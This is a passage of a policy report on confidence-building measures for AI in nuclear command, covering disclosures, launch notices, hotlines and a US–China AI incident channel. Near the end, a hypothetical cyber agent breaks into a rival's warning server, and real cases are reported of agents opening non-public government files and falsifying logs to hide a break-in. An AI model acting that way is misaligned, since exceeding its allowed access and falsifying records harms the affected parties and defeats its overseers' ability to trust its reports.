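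Publishing research can help with safeguards that other states cannot observe. Hruby and Miller recommend that the United States publish its research on making AI fail safely, wherever secrecy allows, so that other nuclear powers can use it. Rivals would at least learn which dangers American engineers take seriously, which is more than they learn from a general assurance. Kimball notes that Russia told the NPT review conference in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. An American planner cannot learn from that statement how Russian warning data reach the Kremlin.

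A safeguard can prevent accidents even if it is kept secret. For example, a warning channel that bypasses a faulty AI model makes a mistaken American launch less likely even if no one in Russia knows about it. However, Russian officers who are unaware of the channel will continue to plan for a mistaken launch.

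## Sharing information: doctrines, definitions, notifications and incident reports

Governments could reassure rivals about such safeguards by telling them how they use AI around their nuclear forces, how they test it and what has gone wrong. They have little experience of doing this for AI, but they have notified each other of missile launches and troop exercises for decades, and that record gives some idea of what to expect.

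### How disclosure changes a rival's estimate

Suppose Russian analysts think there is an even chance that the United States is careful about AI in its warning system, and an American official then declares that humans remain in control. The analysts learn almost nothing, because a careless government would make the same declaration. A disclosure makes a state look safer only if a careful state is more likely to make it than a careless state is.

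Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, as it did for alarms:

odds that the state is careful after the disclosure = odds before × (chance that a careful state would disclose ÷ chance that a careless state would disclose)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of careful states and 90% of careless ones would make the declaration. Analysts who thought a state was 50% likely to be careful would raise that estimate only to 51% after it did so, because the promise is easy for careless states to make too. If 60% of careful states but only 10% of careless ones would let foreign experts question their engineers about test results, a state's agreement to this would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

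Political scientists call the second kind of disclosure a costly signal. Andrew Kydd argued in 2000 that a state reassures a rival by making a concession that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make. Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops is an example, because a leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep them. To make this kind of disclosure about AI, a careless state would have to reveal its failures or forge test records good enough to survive expert questions.

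A full account of a warning system would show an enemy how to deceive it, so even a careful state may have good reasons to stay silent, and its silence is only weak evidence of danger. The best disclosures are those that a careful state can make with little difficulty or risk but a careless state cannot.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on making AI models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable, so companies can share their safety research while keeping their capabilities research private. The Kennedy administration set a nuclear precedent in 1962 when it publicly described the coded locks it was fitting to American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Safety information about a warning system is harder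 to share without risk, because a test that shows which false signals the system resists may also show which ones could fool it.

### Where the proposals came from

Most of the current ideas date from 2022 and 2023. Puscas proposed a roadmap for mapping the risks of military AI and then choosing measures to fit them, because the consequences of an error vary so much. An AI system that sends supplies to the wrong unit causes a nuisance, while one that steers a drone across a tense border could cause a crisis. She considered published national AI doctrines an early CBM, although most states had none and few had one specific to defence.

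The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took a more practical approach in a project for the US State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which the players advised a national leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. The organisers added AI in stages, starting with individual tools and a rival's response to them. They then merged the data into one stream, fed it to a program that advised on decisions, had an enemy attack the program, and finally added targeting.

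The players trusted human sources more than machines. They soon worried about the other side's AI as well, fearing that a rival in a hurry would skip testing. Some suggested telling the adversary that their own systems were still in research and development. The adversary would have had little reason to believe them, since a state that had already deployed the systems could send the same message.

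Wehsener and colleagues then arranged the project's measures on 12 scales, each running from little effort and international collaboration to a lot of both. The scale for testing, for example, starts with an American official promising that the United States will write and follow its own standards for nuclear systems, and ends with a multilateral agreement on standards, with inspections.

These scales are useful for listing options, but they don't estimate how much danger each measure would remove. They also combine effort and collaboration into one quantity, even though a state could publish detailed test results on its own, at considerable risk, and 50 states could sign a vague declaration with little effort. Wehsener and colleagues wanted Chinese and Russian views included, but they note that both governments had largely avoided such discussions, so the scales mostly reflect what people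 in Washington and Silicon Valley thought feasible.

Later in 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and international security in general. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and campaign groups. Shoker and colleagues list the measures the participants chose: hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises and attempts to break each other's systems, and shared test data.

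The most recent of these proposals, in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, focuses on nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) want nuclear-armed states to publish national declarations of how they plan to integrate AI, which the UN Security Council could then endorse. Common standards for safety and performance might follow. Much of this resembles the 2023 lists, which suggests that governments had adopted little from them by 2025.

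The table lists kinds of information roughly from least to most sensitive, though a detailed policy statement can reveal more than a vague accident report.

| What a state shares | What the receiver learns | What the sender risks | Taken up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | The official limits on AI, and who is responsible | Criticism if practice differs | Several pledges of human control, few details |
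| Glossary | What the sender's promises cover | Exposing which systems it counts as nuclear | A general nuclear glossary in 2015; no public one on AI |
| Testing standards | Which faults the sender looks for | Helping a rival build better systems | Partly public for civilian AI; no joint standard for nuclear systems |
| Notice of exercises and launches | That unusual activity is planned | Showing where to point sensors | Long practice for troops and missiles, not for AI |
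| Accident reports | How systems and crews fail | Showing an enemy how to cause the failure again | Public databases of civilian cases; no known exchange on nuclear AI |
| Joint tabletop exercises | How the other side reasons in a crisis | Revealing its likely decisions | Experts from the P5 took part in 2023 |

### Policy statements and definitions

Some policy statements reveal much more than others. In December 2024, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, told a newspaper that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, he explained that his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing even for some routine operations. An American analyst learns more from this than from a pledge, because Karakaev admitted a weakness and confirmed that AI was entering the missile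 force. The word "currently" also suggests that the policy could change. The British defence ministry revealed little in 2025 when it answered a member of parliament's question about AI in nuclear command by saying that research to identify and reduce the risks was under way.

Such statements can also offend states without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from some of these states feared that a promise of human control would make it seem legitimate for humans to decide on nuclear use. Because they objected, the final version of the 2023 US political declaration left out nuclear decisions.

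A promise is hard to interpret if the two sides define its terms differently. Su and colleagues write that in China, NC3 mainly refers to software and applications for the technical side of command, a narrower meaning than the American one. A joint promise about AI in NC3 might therefore cover American warning satellites but not their Chinese equivalents, even if both sides act in good faith.

Specialists within one country can also use the same term differently. In the 2023 exercise, AI researchers used "explainability" for techniques that make a model's output understandable, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model reached its conclusion. Two governments that promised "explainable" AI could easily expect different things, as they could with "human control".

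In 2015 the P5 published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, in a project led by China. It took several years, and critics thought the result small for so much work. A similar glossary for AI would still fill an obvious gap with little risk to anyone's secrets, and if states disagreed over a definition, they would at least learn where their promises differ.

### Testing standards

A government can publish its testing standards without publishing the results. Rivals then learn which faults its engineers look for and how much evidence they demand before a system enters service. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI is unusually suitable for this kind of disclosure because much of it began as a commercial technology. Companies have already made some of their standards and tests public, so diplomats can cite them more easily than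 a classified military programme. The centre also expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement would stay relevant for years, even if the models change every few months.

Players in the 2023 exercise saw a dilemma in sharing tests with an adversary. A better-tested warning system is less likely to start a war by mistake, but the tests might also help the adversary build a better weapon. Whether to share probably depends on the system. The United States has a strong reason to want Russian warning computers to recognise false alarms, but much less reason to help Russia test software for finding American submarines.

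Shoker and colleagues suggest disclosures that reveal even less. A government could say which official must approve a new use of AI, or which capabilities require extra approval. It could also publish a system card, a document that AI companies use to describe what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found. Shoker and colleagues want the cards for military systems to cover automation bias as well.

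A card of this kind could help outsiders make sense of an accident. After a 2021 UN report said that an autonomous weapon, the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, had been used in Libya, specialists argued about whether it had acted on its own. But a rival usually can't test the model a card describes, and a government might exaggerate or understate the model's abilities. AI companies now routinely publish such cards, but no government is known to have published one for software in its nuclear command system.

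### Notice of exercises

The Vienna Document contains the fullest rules for announcing military activity. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted it in 1990, building on the 1975 Helsinki measures, and have revised it several times. Under the 2011 version, a state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves 9,000 or more troops, or that exceeds set thresholds for tanks or artillery. It must invite observers if 13,000 or more troops take part. States also exchange data on their forces each year and accept a limited number of inspections.

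Early experience was encouraging. In August 1987, under an agreement that preceded the Vienna Document, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, so letting them in was a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

Russia later used gaps in the rules. The Vienna Document does not require advance notice of a "snap" exercise, which is one called without warning to the troops involved. In February 2014, Russia called such an exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. For the 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the level that requires observers, though Western governments suspected the number was much larger.

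The document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine did this on 11 February 2022, when Russian forces had gathered on its borders. Russia gave no satisfactory explanation, stayed away from the meetings that followed, and invaded on 24 February. The procedure could not have stopped a leader who had decided on war. But Russia's response still gave other states some information, because a government with a harmless explanation could easily have provided it.

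A state might give notice before an exercise in which AI helps to assess attacks or direct forces. Its rival would then know that the unusual radar or communications activity was planned. The snap exercises suggest that such a rule should have few exceptions, and that the notice period should depend on what the AI does, because AI can change how a force behaves without adding soldiers.

### Missile launches, and China's test of July 2026

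Notices of missile launches have a better record. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and by most accounts they have done so through several crises. More than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement that includes launch notices, but compliance has been uneven and China remains outside it.

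These agreements probably survive because they require so little of states. A state that gives notice has already decided to launch, and other states would see the missile anyway. Giving notice also protects that state, which would suffer if a rival mistook the test for an attack.

Even so, a notice is useful only if it reaches the people who monitor for launches. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The same failure could happen with AI software that assesses launches. The software would need to receive the notices too, and it would need protection against false notices from an enemy.

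China's missile test on 6 July 2026 shows the difference between giving notice and having an agreement to give it. A Chinese submarine fired a strategic missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. The Chinese navy said "relevant countries were informed in advance", according to Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026), but did not name them.

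Australia, New Zealand and Japan confirmed that China had notified them of its submarine-launched missile test over the Pacific, according to reports collected in *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). Papua New Guinea's foreign minister said the Chinese ambassador had phoned him about it. New Zealand said Pacific nations had two hours' notice, according to *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (Hurriyet Daily News, 2026).

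It is unclear whether China notified the United States before the test. In its statement on the test, the State Department called for a "regularized notification arrangement" covering all intercontinental-range missile and space launches, and said the other four P5 members had made such commitments. That wording is consistent with China having given either no notice or a single informal one. The Pentagon said at the time of China's previous Pacific test, in September 2024, that China had given the United States some advance notice.

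Two hours' notice is enough to warn a radar crew if the message travels quickly. But the 1988 agreement requires 24 hours, and when an ambassador phones a foreign minister, someone still has to pass the warning to the armed forces. The larger weakness is that China chooses when to give notice and to whom, so nobody can rely on receiving it. If a warning centre knew that China always announced its tests, it would have reason to suspect that an unannounced launch was not a test. Without such a rule, the absence of a notice is hard to interpret.

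### Accident reports

States can learn from each other's accident reports how equipment and crews fail, and sharing a report shows that a state looks for its own mistakes. In 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Shoker and colleagues cite the investigation, which found that new touchscreen controls had confused the crew. After American investigators published their findings, the US Navy decided to go back to physical throttles, and other navies with touchscreens could learn from the report without having a similar accident.

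Reports about nuclear systems are harder to share. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers that August for breaking procedure. A 2005 agreement between the two countries did not require notice, since it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and did not get one, so it had to rely on India's account of the cause.

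The workshop participants suggested an international database of security incidents involving foundation models, but could not agree on what counts as an incident, why a government or company would report one, or how to verify a report. Other industries encourage reporting by removing names or using a trusted third party. That would work less well here because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and few of them have warning satellites, so readers could often guess who had sent a report.

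A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a better starting point. Each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and applies regardless of the technology involved, so it could already cover a false alarm produced by AI or an attempt to deceive an AI system. The two governments could simply confirm that they read it this way. They would still need a reliable channel for these notifications, which the next section discusses.

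For incidents that don't require an urgent message, a state could wait some months and then describe the type of fault without naming the system. This would protect its defences while still letting engineers elsewhere check whether their own software had the same problem.

### Joint exercises and the P5 process

In a joint tabletop exercise, each side sees how the other reasons, including what it considers a threat and whom it would call. Participants may also discover dangers that neither side had considered. A government that sends its own officials risks revealing how they would really behave, so governments tend to leave such games to retired officials and academics. Shoker and colleagues warn that even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low.

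*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes confidential meetings that the European Leadership Network held in 2023 with experts from all the P5 states. The network first commissioned surveys of the literature and debates in China, France, Russia and Britain, because most published work concerned the United States. At a second workshop, the experts worked through two tabletop exercises on how a crisis might develop if one side believed its adversary had put AI into nuclear command.

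The research found that all five states see value in AI for understanding a situation, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All stress human oversight, though Saltini could not tell how far their ideas of it overlap. They bring AI into nuclear command in different ways because their doctrines, military cultures and relations between civilian and military leaders differ. Their aims for military AI also vary. The United States wants to keep its technological lead, Russia links AI to its standing and sovereignty, and France wants to avoid depending on others. Experts more generally disagree about whether deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, is fit for nuclear command at all.

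Saltini recommended that the five states quickly agree on a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command, but they have not announced one. Experts can agree to things, particularly in private, that their governments won't. The shared enthusiasm for AI in early warning may also partly explain the lack of an announced moratorium.

The five governments have had their own forum, the P5 process, since about 2010. Senior officials, or sometimes technical experts, meet informally to explain their nuclear doctrines and postures to each other. The process produced the 2015 glossary. In January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five leaders jointly affirmed the Reagan–Gorbachev statement on nuclear war.

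The latest meeting took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Its account relies on anonymous diplomats because none of the five governments had said what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything. France, which chairs the process, had announced in April that it would raise strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and talks on strategic stability. France did not list AI, though it could come up under strategic risks.

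The mood was poor. On 8 October, at a public event nearby, a senior American official repeated accusations that China and Russia had secretly tested nuclear weapons, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". On 6 October, CNN had reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had not.

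Many experts complain that the P5 process meets too rarely and at too low a level for the problems it faces. Its secrecy is easier to defend, since officials can discuss doctrine more openly if they won't be quoted. But the four other nuclear-armed states are not included, as Su and colleagues point out, and India and Pakistan may need such talks as much as anyone. Su and colleagues therefore suggest also using broader forums, such as the REAIM summits, to develop ideas.

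Secrecy may also keep what diplomats learn about a rival's safeguards from ever reaching their own military planners. The five could keep their discussions private and still publish a short agreed summary. Their first joint task could be a list of AI terms.

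## Crisis communication channels

Glossaries and launch notices are used before a crisis. During one, a government may need to ask a rival what is happening and get an answer within minutes. John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had no direct way to do this in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), a history for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, recounts that some of their messages took many hours to arrive, and that at one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

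A useful channel must reach someone with the authority to act, or a duty officer who can wake that person. The receiver needs proof that the message is genuine, and a familiar voice is no longer enough because software can imitate it. The equipment has to keep working through the crisis, perhaps after attacks on satellites or power supplies. The receiver also needs a reason to believe the message, because a government preparing an attack would send reassurances too.

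### The US–Soviet hotline

The United States proposed a direct link with the Soviet Union two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it consisted of teleprinters, not a red telephone, with the American end in the Pentagon. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated.

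*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that officials chose text for the hotline because telephone calls invited hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and bad translation. The two sides encrypted their messages with random keys, each used once and then destroyed. A message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other terminal, although this did not prove who had written it. Operators kept the link working by sending each other test messages around the clock. The Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985) quotes an American test message containing the rules of golf.

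The best-documented use of the Washington-Moscow hotline is from June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. The author Michael Bohn told KSL that Johnson assured Kosygin the American ships rushing to help were not joining the war. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Soviet forces could see the ships, so they could check whether the ships did what Johnson had said.

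Two days later Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting soon ended, partly because Israel had already taken the territory it wanted, but the hotline had made the confrontation worse for a few hours.

Simon and Simon add that the line had been silent for more than three weeks before the war, while the crisis was building. They consider it a poor channel for negotiation because it is faster than the rest of diplomacy. During the war, leaders failed to account for an important meeting between diplomats because news of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. An AI incident could cause the same problem if leaders exchanged accusations faster than engineers could find out what had happened.

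Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and an aide drafted a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter claimed that he sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War. Neither government has published a full list, so nobody can say how often the hotline calmed a crisis.

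Engineers added satellite circuits to the Moscow-Washington hotline in the 1970s, fax in the 1980s and email in 2008, but they did less to help it survive a war. According to Miller, the strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the hotline could not keep the two capitals connected through a nuclear exchange. Leaders would then lose it when they most needed it to agree on a ceasefire.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

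A line reserved for heads of government is poorly suited to routine notices and technical questions. In 1985 William Ury, an American negotiation specialist, proposed a joint US–Soviet centre for controlling crises. The two governments settled for separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, signing the agreement in September 1987 and opening the centres in 1988.

Staff at the nuclear risk reduction centres are on duty at all hours and exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, including notices of missile launches. In their 2026 post *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explain that the American centre has a director from the State Department and a deputy who is a senior military officer, usually from the Air Force.

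The centres' staff use the equipment every day, so they know that it works and what an ordinary message looks like. They can also ask a factual question without involving the presidents, which would help with many AI faults. If an American model began to misread Russian satellite launches, for example, the Washington centre could ask Moscow whether a given launch was planned. But the staff can pass on only what their own government tells them, and a message may not reach the people who need it. In 1995, Russia received Norway's notice of a rocket launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

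Armed forces can also make frequent use of a direct line. When American and Russian aircraft were both flying missions over Syria, staff at their operations centres reportedly spoke as often as 10 or 12 times a day. Both sides had an interest in avoiding a collision, and they could talk without first settling their wider dispute over Syria.

### Calls that China did not answer

American officials suggested a hotline with China in 1971 and expected Beijing to accept it easily, but the two countries did not establish one until 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, which the United States called an accident. China did not answer calls on the new line, and President Jiang Zemin spoke to Bill Clinton a week after the bombing. China also did not answer calls in April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance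 plane collided near the island of Hainan.

A separate Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese defence ministries dates from 2008. China did not use it during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and cancelled several sets of military talks in protest. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China refused a call from the US defence secretary. Its defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Elmgren and Koh report that setting up a call on this link takes 48 hours' notice, so it would be hard to use quickly even if both sides were willing.

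| Channel | Who it connects | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Heads of government | 19 messages in six days in 1967, some reassuring and some threatening |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Duty staff in Washington and Moscow | Regular exchange of notices |
| US–China hotline, 1998 | Governments, at the highest level | Calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Defence ministries | Dormant in August 2022; call refused in February 2023 |
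| US–Russian line over Syria, 2010s | Air operations centres | Reportedly up to 10 or 12 calls a day |
| US–China AI-incident channel, announced in 2026 | Not announced | No public sign that it is working |

One explanation for the silence is how China makes decisions. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A junior officer who answered early could contradict the position Beijing later took.

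A government can also ignore a call deliberately, because refusing it is an easy way to show displeasure and taking it might suggest that relations are normal. Some Chinese officials reportedly think crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. On that reasoning, American forces keep their distance because they are unsure what would follow an accident.

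American officials tend to see a call as a way to find out what has happened, so they want to make it early and argue about blame later. They have doubts too, and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has warned that hotlines can carry propaganda and deception. The American messages of 1971 and 1979 also give Beijing some reason to expect pressure when the Americans call.

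China's approach did limited harm in 1999 and 2001, when neither side feared an attack within the hour. It would be far more dangerous after a warning system failed, because the other side would have to interpret the silence, and an attacker would also have reason not to answer.

### The channel announced in September 2026

Washington and Beijing are trying to set up a communication channel for AI. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China had confirmed the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, following President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A veteran American diplomat wrote in ChinaTalk that earlier talks had turned into airings of grievances.

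In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that she thinks China now has a real incentive to support crisis communication. The American company Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to only a limited set of users. According to Lee, Beijing first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

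The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. Each government said it had agreed to a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version refers to super intelligence, or SI, and the Chinese version refers to AI. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term.

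Neither sentence mentions or excludes military or nuclear systems. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that the governments did not define an incident, describe how the channel would work or name the agencies that would use it. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

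The two countries' trade negotiators might run the channel for incident notices, since they negotiated it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the notices to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in trade talks, shortly before the September summit. Fudan University in Shanghai had noted in May that the trade teams were reportedly coordinating the AI talks, partly because they already met often. This arrangement may protect the talks from military disputes. But if an incident happened overnight, a Treasury official would be unlikely to know whether an American program had entered a Chinese warning network.

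Progress since then has been slight. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. It does not mention the November session of the dialogue. The two leaders could still use their meeting in Miami to name the people who will answer notifications.

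Elmgren and Koh propose a crisis communication channel between the United States and China. The State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests leading companies' models. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. The channel would carry voluntary, factual notices, and regular non-emergency messages would keep it in working order.

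In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a broader standing body with civilian and military groups to agree on definitions and review incidents. They model it on US–China maritime safety talks that began in 1998. China cancelled a round of those talks after Pelosi's visit, so the model is vulnerable to the political disruption they are trying to avoid. For military AI in the physical world, they would adapt existing defence communication lines.

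Even people who oppose limits on American AI can accept a crisis channel. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable agreement but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers. That probably makes a channel easier to create than any other measure the United States and China have discussed, but it also makes it easy for them to announce one and leave it unstaffed.

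### A military hotline and CATALINK

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated hotline between the American and Chinese armed forces for AI incidents. His proposal was published in September 2026 through a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In his scenario, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Over the hotline, the first government could say that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times.

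"Still under investigation" is probably the most useful of his three messages, because it could be true within minutes. A military line would also reach the people who control the forces, but China has repeatedly left this kind of line unanswered.

Leaders could partly remedy this by approving a few short messages in peacetime. A duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived and that someone was checking, without committing Beijing or Washington to an account of what had happened. This would fit China's system better than asking junior officers to improvise.

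CATALINK is a proposed hotline that would connect more than two states and keep working in wartime. It came from a workshop on nuclear crisis communication held by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security. The Institute for Security and Technology is now developing it. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) divides the design into three parts: a simple device for each leader, called the Puck; a network called ROCCS, which would carry messages over whatever links still worked; and shared rules for using them. According to the report, parts of today's nuclear command systems would probably fail under real stress.

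*Close Calls* (2022), an article in the International Journal of Communication, describes the project as using open-source technology and encryption. Open designs matter because no Chinese or Russian leader would trust a sealed American device. Engineers in each country could inspect an open design and build their own devices from it. Encryption would show which device sent a message, but an intruder or a disloyal aide might be using it.

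Connecting several states on one network could help in a crisis involving, for example, China, India and Pakistan, where a message to one rival might alarm another. It could also leave a leader facing several conflicting messages at once. No nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted CATALINK, and a more robust network would not have helped in 2001, when calls went unanswered.

### A worked case: an AI agent in a warning network

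Suppose state A defends its military networks with an autonomous cyber agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own. The agent traces some suspicious traffic to a server in state B and breaks in. Nobody in A knows that B's early-warning satellites send data through that server. The times below are invented.

| Time | What A knows | What B sees | What A can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
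| Start | The agent seems to be working normally | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 hours | Unusual traffic, with no clear target | An intruder on a server used for nuclear warning; staff disconnect it and lose some satellite data | Nothing, unless B asks |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | B says someone has broken in | Partial loss of warning during a tense week | "We have your message and are checking" |
| 3 hours | Its own agent reached the server; operators have stopped it | The activity ends | The agent was ours, and so far we have found no order to enter your network |
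| Several days | Which files the agent opened, if the records are intact | The results of its own investigation | A fuller account |

State A's leaders learn of the problem from State B, so an incident channel would have to handle questions as well as admissions. Questions matter more than admissions in the first hour.

One real case suggests that three hours may be optimistic. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the company told the government in September. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes it as a health data portal. The dates do not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access. Either way, a friendly government waited about three months for news of a civilian incident. A's government might not know either if a private company ran the agent. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that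 both the United States and China would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home.

A may also be unable to trust its own records. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If A's agent falsified logs, A could unknowingly send B a false account.

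Even a simple exchange could take 25 minutes, nearly the whole flight of a long-range missile. Suppose B needs five minutes to write its question, A needs five to translate it and five to find someone with the authority to answer, and the reply takes five to write and five to translate. If the two sides had agreed on standard messages in both languages, B could choose one in a minute and a duty officer in A could answer within two minutes. The channel would then be fast enough to be useful even if the damaged warning system raised an alarm.

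B may still not believe the answer, because blinding an enemy's satellites is a sensible first step in a surprise attack, and an attacker would also call it an accident. "Accident" might also be only half true, if A meant to spy on some other server in B. B's officials might wonder whether the intruder could tamper with the line, so it should not run through any network that the two states are meant to discuss on it.

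Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is the start of an attack. A's claim that it was an accident would not change that estimate on its own. But suppose A also tells B how to find and remove the agent, and B confirms that the instructions work. If half of innocent governments would do this but only one in ten attackers would, B's estimate falls to about 5%. Sharing the instructions would be a costly signal because it exposes one of A's cyber tools.

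The proposed civilian channel might not cover such a message. Elmgren and Koh would use a different channel for clearly hostile incidents that officials attribute to a state, but for the first hours nobody knows whether this incident is hostile. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The safest rule would be to route messages according to which systems the agent has accessed, since B knows that long before anyone knows who sent the agent or why. Reports of any intrusion into a system tied to nuclear warning would then go to military duty officers and leaders at once, whether or not the two countries had agreed to ban such intrusions.

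B might respond before the first message arrives, especially if its own defences are automatic. Brookings warns that retaliating with AI-enabled systems creates new chances for those systems to fail or provoke the other side. The first standard message could therefore ask both sides to suspend automatic cyber responses for an hour. A could stop its other agents near B's networks and keep its missiles and bombers at their normal readiness. B could check that readiness with any satellites still working.

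## Rules of conduct between rival forces

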